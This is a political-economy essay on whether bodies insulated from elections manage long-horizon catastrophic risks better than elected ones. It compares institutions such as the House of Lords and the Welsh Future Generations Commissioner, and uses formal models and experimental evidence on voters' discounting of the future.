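# Do institutions insulated from elections handle long-horizon catastrophic risks better?

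## What it means for a public body to be insulated from elections

A public body is insulated from elections when voters cannot remove the people who run it. Independent central banks are the best-known example. Unelected officials set interest rates, and a change of government does not by itself replace them. Courts, audit offices, many regulators and some second chambers of parliament are similarly protected. In recent decades reformers have proposed such bodies to protect the long-term future, and several countries have set them up, on the theory that elected politicians rarely look past the next election.

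The theory matters most for long-horizon catastrophic risks, meaning dangers of very large harm that build over decades, or that are unlikely in any one year but likely over many. Most elected governments serve terms of three to five years, according to *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a survey for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. A minister who pays for protection against a distant danger bears the cost at once, while the benefit may arrive under somebody else. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, the political philosopher Simon Caney recalls that Ronald Reagan's budget director reportedly declined in 1981 to spend political capital "on some other guy's problem in 2010". Political scientists use the term electoral cycle for both the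 interval between elections and the changes in policy that follow it.

### Short-termism and where it comes from

Short-termism is giving later costs and benefits less weight than good reasons justify. Some discounting is sensible, and González-Ricoy mentions two good reasons for it in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*. If later generations will be richer, it may be fair to leave them more of the costs, and money committed to a distant benefit cannot earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. But governments also pass up investments that are worthwhile even after such discounting. González-Ricoy cites an estimate that a dollar spent on preschool education for disadvantaged African-American children yields about $12 in long-term social gains after discounting at 5 percent a year, a rate at which a benefit thirty years away counts for less than a quarter of its face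 value.

The literature usually sorts the causes of short-termism into motives, knowledge and institutional capacity. Motives include voters' impatience and politicians' wish to stay in office, which favour policies that bring benefits before the next election. Problems of knowledge include ignorance, uncertainty about the future and biases in how people think about it. The philosophers John and MacAskill suggest in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that decision-makers facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it resembled SARS and MERS, the two coronavirus outbreaks they remembered, instead of forecasting from the new virus's own rates of spread and fatality. Institutional capacity can fall short even when officials are well informed and well meaning, because their state may be too weak or corrupt to carry out a long plan, other countries may free-ride on their efforts, or their successors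 may cancel the work.

The boundaries between these causes are blurry. González-Ricoy reports Shane Frederick's finding that people valued future lives below present ones largely because they doubted that the future people would exist or that the investment would reach them. The preference disappeared once Frederick controlled for that doubt, so the apparent motive was mostly a problem of knowledge. Scholars also disagree about how to classify elections. González-Ricoy counts the wish for re-election as a motive, while John and MacAskill list electoral incentives among the institutional causes because the rules of office create them.

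On either classification, elections are only one cause among several. Insulating officials from voters does not give them money, legal powers or more knowledge about the future. Elections also may not explain most of the problem, because democracies all hold them yet differ greatly in how much debt they run up, how much they invest in education and how well they preserve their forests. González-Ricoy concludes that researchers should ask what makes some democracies more far-sighted than others. Governments that face little electoral pressure have no obvious advantage, since Averchenkova and colleagues see no evidence that autocracies use their greater freedom to benefit the future.

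### Three kinds of long-horizon risk

Climate change is the standard case of a risk that accumulates slowly. Caney borrows the phrase "creeping environmental problems" from the environmental scientist Michael Glantz for dangers whose evidence arrives gradually and which become fully visible only when they are very costly to fix. People also forget past conditions and come to see present ones as normal. Scientists overcame that obstacle long ago for climate change, however. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issued its first assessment in 1990, and action since then has been delayed largely because its costs come early and its benefits late.

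Pandemics are rare and sudden. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year. The chance of at least one is then about 10 percent over a five-year term (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 64 percent over fifty years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A country that neglects its preparations for fifty years will therefore probably suffer for it, but roughly nine in ten of the governments responsible will leave office without a severe pandemic exposing their neglect.

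Advanced artificial intelligence, like other new hazards, has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Estimates have to rest on arguments about mechanisms and on tests of existing systems, and informed people disagree widely about the results. Judging a new threat by the last similar one, a habit John and MacAskill describe, is especially dangerous when the threat has no precedent.

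Insulation should therefore help more with some risks than others, if it helps at all. It should be most likely to help where the facts are well established and the obstacle is deciding who pays and when, as with climate policy. With a new hazard, the first obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and an appointed official may know as little as an elected one.

### Two ways of tying politicians' hands

An insulating device moves authority or advice to people whom voters cannot remove, while a constraining device leaves elected officials in charge but binds them to a rule they cannot easily break. Examples of constraints include a statutory target for cutting emissions, a tax whose proceeds can go to only one purpose, and a constitutional duty that courts enforce. Many arrangements combine the two. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* constrains public bodies by requiring them to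 set and pursue well-being objectives, and it creates a commissioner to monitor them, which is intended as an insulating device.

Insulated bodies differ in their powers. Agencies, such as central banks and constitutional courts, can make binding decisions, while watchdogs can only advise, monitor and report. Most of the bodies that governments have created for future generations are watchdogs. A few have had somewhat more power. Israel's commissioner, created in 2001, could delay legislation, and Hungary's, created in 2008, could suspend administrative orders, but neither office kept its powers for long.

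González-Ricoy thinks constraining devices generally work better, but grants insulated bodies one advantage, flexibility. Officials with discretion can respond when estimates of climate damage change, whereas a fixed rule may lock in an old estimate. That discretion is also the main weakness of insulation, because independence does not make officials far-sighted. González-Ricoy cites research suggesting that central bankers and judges are no less partisan than ordinary citizens. An official whom nobody can remove is free to care about 2100, but also to pursue a private enthusiasm or do very little. Because future people cannot complain, much depends on what the official's mandate requires and who checks the work.

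### The parts of insulation

"Independent" is too coarse a term to test, but it can be split into questions that anyone can check against a statute or rulebook: who appoints the members, how long they serve, on what grounds they can be removed, who sets the budget, how broad the mandate is, and what legal powers the body has. The first four concern protection from pressure, and the last two determine what the body can do with that protection.

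A body that never faces voters can still come under electoral pressure if ministers who do face them choose its head and decide its funding. In the table, "strong" protection means that neither voters nor the government of the day control that part of the arrangement, "partial" means that their control is limited or indirect, and "weak" means that they control it almost completely.

| | House of Lords | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Finland's Committee for the Future | UK National Risk Register |
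|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Weak: monarch, on the prime minister's advice | Weak: Welsh Ministers, after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament | Weak: voters elect the MPs, and parliament assigns them | Partial: the civil service recruits on merit, but its officials serve ministers |
| Tenure | Strong: life | Strong: seven years | Weak: one parliamentary term | Strong: careers outlast governments |
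| Removal | Strong: prison, misconduct or non-attendance | Partial: ministers may dismiss a commissioner they find unfit, unable or unwilling | Weak: voters, at the next election | Partial: officials have job protection, but ministers can redirect their work |
| Budget | Strong: the House prepares its own estimate | Weak: Welsh Ministers decide | Partial: parliament pays, not the government | Weak: part of a government department's spending |
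| Mandate | Very broad, with no special duty to the future | Broad, with an explicit duty to future generations | Broad and explicitly about the future | Narrow: emergencies the country may face |
| Legal powers | Considerable: delays most bills, can reject secondary legislation | Modest: reviews, and recommendations that bodies must follow or answer | Slight: reports and opinions | None: informs planning |

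Politicians can choose who joins the House of Lords, the UK's upper house, but have very little control over members afterwards. A commission vets nominees for propriety, but it can only advise. According to the Institute for Government's *Joining and leaving the House of Lords*, Boris Johnson appointed Peter Cruddas, a former Conservative Party official, against the commission's advice in 2020. PoliticsHome's *Sadiq Khan To Join The House Of Lords* (2026) reported 26 new peers as Keir Starmer's premiership ended. Inherited seats, the main exception to this pattern, ended on 29 April 2026, though the House of Lords Library records that many of their holders then received life peerages.

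Once they join the House of Lords, peers have no constituents and serve no fixed term. A committee of the House proposed in July 2026 to phase in a retirement age, starting at 85 in 2029 and falling to 80. This would change the membership substantially. Figures in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026), imply that imposing a limit of 80 in July 2029, without phasing it in, would remove 250 current members, not counting bishops. A retirement age would still not give voters or the prime minister control over any individual peer.

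The House of Lords is neither an agency nor a watchdog. Peers can delay most bills for about a year, but they cannot amend bills that the Speaker of the Commons certifies as concerning only tax and spending, or delay them beyond a month (Institute for Government, *The Parliament Acts*). Much of what a government does about a long-term risk is spending. Peers can also reject secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts, but they very rarely do. A bill to extend a parliament beyond five years is one of the few that the Commons cannot pass without the Lords' consent, so the unelected house can veto postponing an election.

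The Welsh commissioner has nearly the opposite profile. The office has a duty that none of its peers has, to act as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs", but its protection is much weaker. The commissioner's seven-year term is longer than any term of the Welsh parliament, but the Welsh Ministers control the office's resources. Under Schedule 2 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, they approve the number of staff and their pay, fund the office in the amounts and on the conditions "they think appropriate", and may modify its budget estimate before the parliament sees it. According to the commissioner's website, a cross-party group appointed the present commissioner, but in law the choice belongs to the ministers, who are among the public bodies whose work the commissioner assesses.

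Under section 20 of the Act, the commissioner can formally review a public body, require information from it and issue recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative, and it must publish its reasons if it declines. The commissioner must also publish a main report at least a year before each Welsh general election. That timing is sensible for influencing party manifestos, and it shows that even this office works to the electoral timetable.

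Finland's Committee for the Future, which dates from 1993, is made up of sitting MPs who face re-election, so it is not insulated. It is a useful comparison because any success it has had must come from something other than protection from voters, perhaps from its dedicated time and subject.

Civil servants in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, write the UK's National Risk Register, basing it on the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). For each risk, they describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of an event, as a basis for planning. They keep their jobs when governments change, but they work for ministers and cannot compel any department to act on what they write.

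The four bodies differ in so many ways at once that a simple comparison of insulated and elected institutions would mislead. If the Lords handled some risk better than the Welsh commissioner, the reason could be life tenure, but it could equally be the power to delay bills or having several hundred members instead of one.

### What it would mean to handle a risk well

Handling a risk means noticing it, warning of it, obtaining action, and sustaining that action. A body can do well on one step and fail on the next. By 1990, for example, scientists had noticed the danger of climate change and governments had received formal warnings. Yet Caney reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by 2.2 percent a year in the decade after 2000, up from 1.3 percent a year between 1970 and 2000. According to Caney, research on disasters also often finds no response to a risk despite good evidence that it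 is high.

A body's ability to notice dangers can be judged by whether it identified them before others did and got them roughly right. A register that lists a pandemic but names the wrong disease has only partly succeeded. To warn, a body must get its message to people who can act, in a form they can use, even when the message embarrasses the government. Protection from dismissal and budget cuts should matter most for warning. John and MacAskill would go further and let bodies of this kind set their own research agenda, have professional associations choose the researchers, and require legislators to read and respond to the findings.

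It is harder to credit a watchdog with action, because it cannot spend money or pass laws. It succeeds only if someone with power does something they would not otherwise have done, and counting published reports or accepted recommendations does not show that this happened. The fair comparison is with what elected institutions would have done without the watchdog. González-Ricoy adds that existing institutions deserve no presumption in their favour, since they too can fail future generations.

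In theory, insulation seems best suited to the step of sustaining action. Flood defences, vaccine stockpiles and emissions cuts all need support through several elections, and a body whose members outlast governments could provide some continuity. But it can do this only if it survives, and most insulated bodies exist under ordinary statutes that a later majority can repeal. González-Ricoy warns that because long-term investments involve sunk costs, creating a fragile institution may be worse than creating none.

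## What theory predicts about elections, delegation and rare disasters

Economists first modelled electoral short-termism as a problem of inflation and unemployment. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), William Nordhaus assumed that voters judge a government mainly by the recent state of the economy, and that stimulus reduces unemployment quickly but raises inflation more slowly. Under these assumptions, a government that wants another term will tighten policy soon after an election, when voters have years to forget the pain. It will loosen policy shortly before the next election, so that unemployment falls before the vote and much of the inflation comes after it. Over many cycles, the country ends up with more inflation than voters would choose if they took the long view.

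The same reasoning applies to spending on disasters, but Nordhaus's model assumes that voters are fooled in the same way every term. Later economists found reasons for poor long-term policy that do not depend on anyone being forgetful.

### Promises that governments cannot keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees there. People build anyway, because they can see that any government will want to protect the houses once they exist, and the government pays for the levees. Each decision is sensible at the time, but the result is worse than if a law had banned building there.

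Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, x inflation, xᵉ expected inflation and λ a positive constant. A policymaker who takes expectations as fixed gains from a little extra inflation. But people foresee this, so xᵉ rises to match x, the bracketed term falls to zero, and the country gets higher inflation while unemployment stays at u*.

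Kydland and Prescott stress that this failure is "not due to myopia". Their policymakers consider the entire future and share the public's goals, but they cannot bind their successors. A binding rule would therefore solve the problem, but longer terms or wiser ministers would not. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, suggest a rule that limits flood relief to 10 percent of a property's pre-flood value. They also say officials can sometimes make a threat credible without a rule, if they are fairly independent of politics or have a reputation for keeping their word.

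Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argues that a government can lower inflation, partly by lowering people's expectations of it, if it appoints an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But such a banker responds worse to large supply shocks, letting employment swing too far, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, finds that an independent bank with a well-chosen inflation target can remove the excess inflation without making employment more volatile, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. With such a target, the government does not need to appoint a banker who is unusually averse to inflation.

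This argument applies best to catastrophic risks where people try to anticipate policy. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as "not a game against nature but, rather, a game against rational economic agents", and climate policy is largely a game against such agents too. A company deciding whether to build a low-carbon steel plant has to guess the carbon price decades ahead, and González-Ricoy notes that giving an independent office some authority over climate policy can make a government's commitment more believable. A virus does not adjust to a government's plans for stockpiling vaccine, so the analogy with central banks is much weaker for pandemic preparedness than for climate policy or building on flood plains. The case for insulating pandemic preparedness from elections has to rest mostly on what voters can and cannot observe.

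### Politicians, judges and slow feedback

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole compare officials who face re-election ("politicians") with officials who do not ("judges"). Most of their conclusions about judges also apply to appointed bureaucrats with secure jobs.

In their model, an official makes one decision in each of two periods, choosing between a popular option and an unpopular one. The official knows which is right, but voters do not. Each right decision is worth one point to voters. Some officials share the voters' aims, while the rest want the opposite. All of them value getting their own way, which Maskin and Tirole call the legacy motive, and all of them enjoy holding office. Politicians face an election between the two periods, and judges simply stay on. Four quantities determine what happens:

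- p is the chance that the popular option is right. It is above one half, and higher when voters know more about the subject.
- π is the chance that an official shares the voters' aims, also above one half.
- δ is the value of staying in office, relative to the value of getting one's way now.
- q is the chance that voters learn before the election whether the first decision was right.

Suppose first that q is zero. Voters who decide by referendum always pick the popular option and can expect 2p points. Judges follow their own views and deliver 2π. Politicians with δ above 1 pander by choosing the popular option whatever they know, then win re-election and do as they like. Voters get p + π, which is halfway between what the referendum and the judge deliver and so never the best of the three. Politicians with δ below 1 follow their own views from the start. Voters re-elect those who chose the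 popular option, because officials who share the voters' aims choose it more often. Voters can then expect π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)], which is always more than judges deliver.

The table shows the expected number of right decisions, out of two, when π is 0.7.

| Who decides | Poorly informed voters (p = 0.6) | Well-informed voters (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
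| Politician who panders | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Politician who follows own views | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| Politician under fast feedback | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Judges are the best choice only if politicians badly want to stay in office and voters know little about the subject. Even then, feedback can reverse the ranking. If politicians know that the unpopular option is right and also prefer it, their choice depends on δ, the value of staying in office, and q, the probability that the truth comes out in time. Choosing the right option gives them a legacy worth 1 and keeps them in office only if the truth comes out, for an expected value of 1 + δq. Pandering keeps them in office unless the truth comes out, for an expected value of δ(1 − q). They therefore do better by pandering when δ(1 − 2q) > 1. Faster feedback raises q, which makes that condition harder to meet.

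When δq exceeds 1, elections can even lead politicians with the wrong aims to make the right decision, because they fear exposure. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the politicians are trying to please voters who will soon be better informed. Voters then get 1 + π, which is more than they can get from judges, because nothing disciplines a judge with bad aims.

Judges also have more reason than politicians to find out which option is right. If finding out takes effort c, and getting their way is worth G to an official, judges will make the effort whenever c is less than (1 − p)G. Politicians will do so only if c is lower still, because learning that the popular option is wrong is not much use to people who would lose their jobs by acting on it. They would rather use opinion polls to find out what voters want.

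Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are most useful when voters are poorly informed, information is hard to acquire and feedback is slow. Most long-horizon risks fit that description. But they also conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, because politicians facing a historic choice care more about their legacy and less about the next election. Catastrophic risks are both technical and momentous, so these conclusions conflict. Dividing the decisions may resolve some of the conflict. An agency seems suited to setting the size of a vaccine stockpile, since no politician will be remembered for it, while ministers could decide whether to close the country's schools in a pandemic.

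Future generations also resemble a minority that loses every vote. In an extension of the model, Maskin and Tirole find that judges do best when the majority's preferred policy is very likely to do a minority great harm. But they assume that some officials side with the minority and others weigh both groups fairly. No official belongs to an unborn generation, so we would need some other reason to expect appointed officials to take its side.

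### A disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year and would cost £300 billion, and that spending £1 billion a year would prevent it completely. The expected loss is £3 billion a year, so prevention is worth three times what it costs and would break even if it removed only a third of the risk. The disaster has a 4.9 percent chance of striking during a five-year term and a 63 percent chance over a century.

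An elected minister can spend £5 billion over the term on prevention, or on something voters will notice, such as shorter hospital waiting lists. Suppose the visible spending raises the government's chance of re-election by 2 percentage points. Because the disaster strikes in only about one term in twenty, prevention would help the government's chances more only if an unprevented disaster reduced them by more than 41 points (2 ÷ 0.049). Few ministers would expect a penalty that large, especially if they can blame their predecessors.

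In Maskin and Tirole's model, if only the disaster itself exposes neglect, voters have about a 4.9 percent chance of learning before the election whether the minister decided well. Full pandering is then possible whenever staying in office is worth at least 11 percent more to the minister than deciding well. Elections can force a minister with the wrong aims to decide well only if staying in office is worth more than twenty times as much.

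Ministers who fund prevention may get no credit for it. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how successful prevention can look like an overreaction afterwards, which erodes trust and makes it harder to act in the next emergency.

In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) reach a similar result even when voters are fully rational. Voters in their model are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the public, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. This happens because voters do not know politicians' motives. Suppose some ministers want a flood-defence programme because it will protect people, and others because their friends will win the contracts. If voters cannot tell whether the country needs the programme, they may take heavy spending as a sign of bad motives,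 so honest ministers will keep spending low to avoid suspicion.

Such suspicion might help explain why governments neglect prevention even though voters seem to like it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025) found strong support in the United States for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. In its 2021 survey of 3,000 Americans, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). If voters want prevention, Maskin and Tirole's pandering politicians should provide it without the decision being insulated from elections. But voters can approve of prevention in general and still distrust a particular minister's £5 billion programme.

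Now suppose an agency takes the decision instead. Its head serves for ten years and has £1 billion a year that can be spent only on prevention. Nobody at the agency loses votes by spending the money, so the minister's main obstacle disappears. Feedback remains poor, though. The disaster has a 9.6 percent chance of striking within ten years, so about nine times out of ten the head will leave before a disaster reveals any bad work.

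An agency head who cares only about disasters could also spend too much, for example £4 billion a year to remove an expected loss of £3 billion. Rogoff's reason for giving inflation only a finite weight applies here too. If ministers set the agency's budget every year, they can still cut the £1 billion and spend it on hospitals, with the same small chance that a disaster will embarrass them before the next election.

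Experts can also draw the wrong lesson from good luck. If the true risk of a disaster is 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is about 60 percent. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that when people understand a risk poorly, they can rationally take too little care after good experiences. This argument doesn't depend on elections, so an agency could make the same mistake.

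A watchdog cannot spend the £1 billion, but it can raise q. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluation boards, such as the US General Accounting Office, which have no control over policy but help voters judge the people who do. They tentatively suggest that monitors are usually unelected because elected ones would have their own reasons to pander.

Suppose the watchdog's audits have a 30 percent chance of turning the minister's neglect into a scandal during the term, and the scandal does a tenth as much electoral damage as the disaster would. The electoral damage a disaster would have to do to persuade the minister to pay for prevention then falls from 41 points to about 25. This is an improvement, though probably not enough by itself. It also depends on the minister having an election to lose, so a watchdog of this kind makes elections work better but can't replace them.

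### Independence does not create concern for the future

In Maskin and Tirole's model, removing elections takes away officials' reason to pander and the chance to dismiss those who turn out badly, but it does not change π, the probability that an official has the right aims. Rogoff's remedy works because the government can find a banker with the desired dislike of inflation. A reformer who wants to protect people in 2100 similarly has to find officials who care about them, and insulating officials from elections does not make them easier to find.

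Expertise is the most common answer, but González-Ricoy points out that we can't infer an official's goals from it. A virologist who heads a pandemic agency may understand the risk well and still prefer funding interesting research to stockpiling masks. Choosing people for their commitments has limits too. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, whom environmental activists would elect from among themselves. González-Ricoy asks why environmentalists should be more far-sighted than other people about education or poverty, on which they would also legislate.

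Officials could use concern for future generations as an excuse. González-Ricoy quotes the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that speaking for future generations may become a "convenient and self-righteous way" to avoid duties to the living. Such misuse is hard to detect when nobody expects results for decades.

Insulation also prevents voters from punishing decision-makers who break a promise, such as one to maintain flood defences. Moving a decision to an independent body may therefore make people less sure that the promised benefits will arrive. This is how González-Ricoy explains Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews's finding that such a move did not increase public support for long-term investments.

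Defenders of insulation usually reply that a narrow mandate makes officials' private motives less important. González-Ricoy mentions a proposal by Dieter Helm and colleagues for an energy agency that would have to meet an emissions target, for instance by setting a carbon tax. Its staff would need only the ordinary wish to do their jobs, not a special concern for future generations, and outsiders could check their progress every year. Parliament could also monitor the agency closely and keep control of its budget and leadership. But a tight mandate leaves less room to respond to new information, and monitoring by elected politicians brings back some of the electoral pressure that the agency was supposed to escape.

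A narrow mandate also needs something to measure, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or doses of vaccine. The danger from a technology that does not exist yet has no comparable unit. This reply is therefore weakest for new hazards, where officials would need a broad mandate and would have to rely most on their own judgement.

Combining insulation with binding rules looks more promising. Buol and Vaughan describe a 1991 law that lets US bank supervisors use their discretion while a bank's capital stays above certain thresholds, but requires specific responses when it falls below them. Rules can also adjust to events without letting politicians evade them. González-Ricoy cites a suggestion that carbon prices or limits could depend on factors that governments cannot easily manipulate, such as new findings in climate science. In the example above, an agency alone would still depend on the minister.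 A law reserving £1 billion a year for prevention would deal with the minister's temptation, and the agency could then decide how to spend the money.

All democracies hold elections, so elections alone cannot explain why some are more far-sighted than others. Under these models, differences in voters' knowledge, the speed of feedback and the quality of officials could explain the variation. González-Ricoy cites research linking far-sighted policy to proportional electoral rules, transparent government, strong institutions and low corruption. None of these shields officials from voters, and transparency does roughly the opposite. Elections might still reduce foresight by a similar amount in every democracy, but comparisons among democracies could not reveal this.

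### Paying officials for results decades later

John and MacAskill apply the theory most boldly, because they try to supply the missing motive directly. Three of their four proposals are fairly modest. They want governments to set up research institutes on long-term problems and to require "posterity impact statements" for bills with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years. They also propose permanent citizens' assemblies to advise on behalf of future generations, each with 50 to 250 randomly selected members who serve for about two years.

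Their fourth proposal is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Its members would be ordinary citizens and experts, again selected at random, and no bill could become law without its consent. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out several decades later. John and MacAskill call this speculative, and think it would require a stronger long-term culture than any modern nation has.

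Tyler John works out the incentives for an assembly of this kind in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. Each assembly would set the bonuses of the one that sat thirty years earlier, knowing that another would judge it thirty years later. Members would therefore want to please their future judges, who would want to please theirs, and the chain could extend far beyond anybody's lifetime. The economist Charlotte Siegmann has proved that this can work if members care much more about their own bonuses than about rewarding their predecessors. They must also expect to live to collect the money, that the assembly will survive, and that they can do the job well enough to earn a reward.

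The same incentives could sustain a corrupt arrangement in which every assembly pays the previous one in full, whatever the previous one did. John expects the assembly's official purpose and the threat of abolition to prevent this, but admits that without small-scale experiments it is hard to know how well the scheme would work.

Rare disasters would be difficult for this scheme too. A disaster with a 1 percent annual chance has a 26 percent chance of striking within thirty years, compared with 4.9 percent within five. The judges would therefore be much more likely than voters to see the members' precautions tested, but in nearly three cases out of four they still would not. John considers whether the judges should assess how decisions turned out or how good they were given what members knew at the time. For rare disasters the second standard seems better, because bonuses based on outcomes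 would mostly reward luck.

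## Experiments with voters and small groups

Theories of electoral short-termism assume either that voters undervalue distant benefits or that they cannot tell which politicians provide them. Researchers can test the first assumption by describing the same policy to randomly assigned groups and varying only how soon its benefits arrive.

### Why people discount distant benefits

In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) ran what they describe as the first direct test, using Social Security, the US public pension programme. They told Americans that the programme would run short of money, and that modest tax rises and benefit cuts now would prevent much larger ones later. Some people read that the crisis was 5 years away, others 10 or 40.

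*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), an early version of the study, covers the first 1,067 respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the reform was 0.40. Support was about 0.10 higher when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, roughly the same gap as that associated with having a college degree. The true effect of a 40-year delay may be larger, because many people in the 40-year group did not believe the date. The median respondent in that group expected trouble in 20 years.

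Jacobs and Matthews attribute most of the gap to uncertainty and found little sign of impatience. Among people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform fell by 18 points out of 100 as the benefits moved from 5 to 40 years away. The delay made no detectable difference among more trusting people.

But the 18-point figure comes from the most favourable of several tests. A standard three-question measure of trust in government did not predict who would discount the future. The pattern became clear only when Jacobs and Matthews used the question about waste alone and asked specifically about willingness to pay. It grew stronger, reaching 18 points, when they also excluded people who had read that the reform would work. Reassuring people that the plan was easy to carry out made no clear difference in this first wave. However, Jacobs and Matthews's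 later account of the research, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), reports that this reassurance significantly reduced the effect of delay.

Respondents also paid little attention to how much they would gain by waiting. In some versions of the experiment, Jacobs and Matthews made the later benefits large enough to keep the annual return constant, but this did not detectably reduce the effect of delay. If people think about catastrophic risks in the same way, telling them that a distant disaster would be enormous may win less support than convincing them that the precautions will last.

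### Whom voters trust with the money

If voters doubt that politicians will keep their promises, their support for a policy should depend on who is in charge of it and what rules bind them. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) tested this in three experiments with representative samples of Americans. In the first, everyone considered raising the gasoline tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges, but the body responsible for the repairs varied. A summary of the research, *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015), reports that support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would oversee the work than when Congress would. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support.

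The other two experiments compared a constraining device with an insulating one. Putting the new revenue into a trust fund that could be spent only on the stated purpose made people more willing to pay for a range of public goods, from environmental protection to border control. Letting unelected, non-partisan officials make the budget decisions had little effect. According to González-Ricoy, Jacobs and Matthews's explanation is that citizens usually do not know what such officials want and would find it hard to work out.

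But the respondents trusted the Army Corps of Engineers, which is unelected, more than Congress, so they did not object to unelected bodies as such. They may have been judging the Corps by its reputation, which a new commission for future generations would not have.

These results suggest that insulation may address the wrong cause of short-termism. There is an obvious case for taking some decisions away from elected politicians if voters are impatient. But if voters are willing to pay for the future and doubt that the money will be spent as promised, the better remedy is to make that promise harder to break. Kydland and Prescott's theory leads to a similar conclusion, since policymakers in their model fail even though nobody is short-sighted.

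A defender of insulation could reply that these experiments measured support, not performance. An agency could maintain a vaccine stockpile for decades without making voters more willing to pay for it, and much of the purpose of insulation is to let such work continue when support is low. The reply is fair, but it is stronger for agencies whose independence is hard to revoke than for those a simple majority can abolish. It is weakest for watchdogs, which need voters or politicians to act on their advice.

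A Finnish experiment also found voters fairly patient, but it casts some doubt on the role of trust. In 2019 Christensen and Rapeli asked 830 adults to choose one policy from each of seven imaginary pairs. The policies differed at random in seven ways, including subject, cost, chance of success and how soon the benefits would arrive. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers compare how much each feature matters.

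Policies whose benefits arrived in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those whose benefits arrived within 2. A wait of 20 to 30 years reduced a policy's chance of being chosen by 3.7 percentage points, while a large tax rise reduced it by about 19. The chance fell by about 6 points when either experts or politicians supported a policy and the other group was sceptical. People wanted both groups to agree, and gave experts' support no more weight than politicians'.

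Ogami (2024) notes in a review of the field, *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, that trust in politicians and parliament did not clearly change how Finns responded to delay. This conflicts with the American result, but the test was weak because only 87 of the Finnish respondents counted as highly trusting. The test also measured general trust, which had not predicted discounting in the early American data either.

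Other surveys have mixed results. According to Ogami, most people in a British experiment gave future generations' welfare at least as much weight as their own generation's, while most Germans in another wanted their government to put present needs first. Europeans generally like spending on education, but support drops considerably if pensions or unemployment benefits must be cut to pay for it. People may also vote differently from how they answer surveys, and American election returns suggest that voters reward disaster relief but not prevention.

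### A game played across generations

Laboratory games have the advantage that people's choices cost them real money, though usually not much. For *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans through an online labour market and put them into groups of five, with each group representing a generation. The first group shares a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, all later groups get nothing. After each generation, there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow.

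Suppose three members take 10 units each and two take 20. The total is 70, so the pool is lost even though most of the group held back. If every generation takes exactly 50, the expected total across all generations is 250 units (50 ÷ 0.2), compared with 100 if the first generation takes everything. But no member of the first generation gets any of the extra 150.

When people chose freely, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none lasted to a fourth. Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. In the example above, the median of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 is 10, so the group takes 50 units and the pool survives. All 20 pools in the voting groups survived until their games ended.

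A purely selfish person would vote to take 20, so voting protects the pool only when enough people care about those who come later. The table illustrates this with a simplified version of the game, in which each person independently cooperates by taking 10 or defects by taking 20. It also includes an arrangement that Hauser and colleagues did not test, in which a randomly chosen person who answers to nobody decides for all five.

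| Chance that each person cooperates | Pool survives if all choose freely | Pool survives if one person decides | Pool survives if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 40% | 32% |
| 68% | 15% | 68% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 88% | 99% |

The unaccountable decider, who resembles Maskin and Tirole's judge, does better than the vote only when most people would defect. If most people would cooperate, reformers would need an official considerably more likely than the average person to care about the future, and insulation alone does not ensure that.

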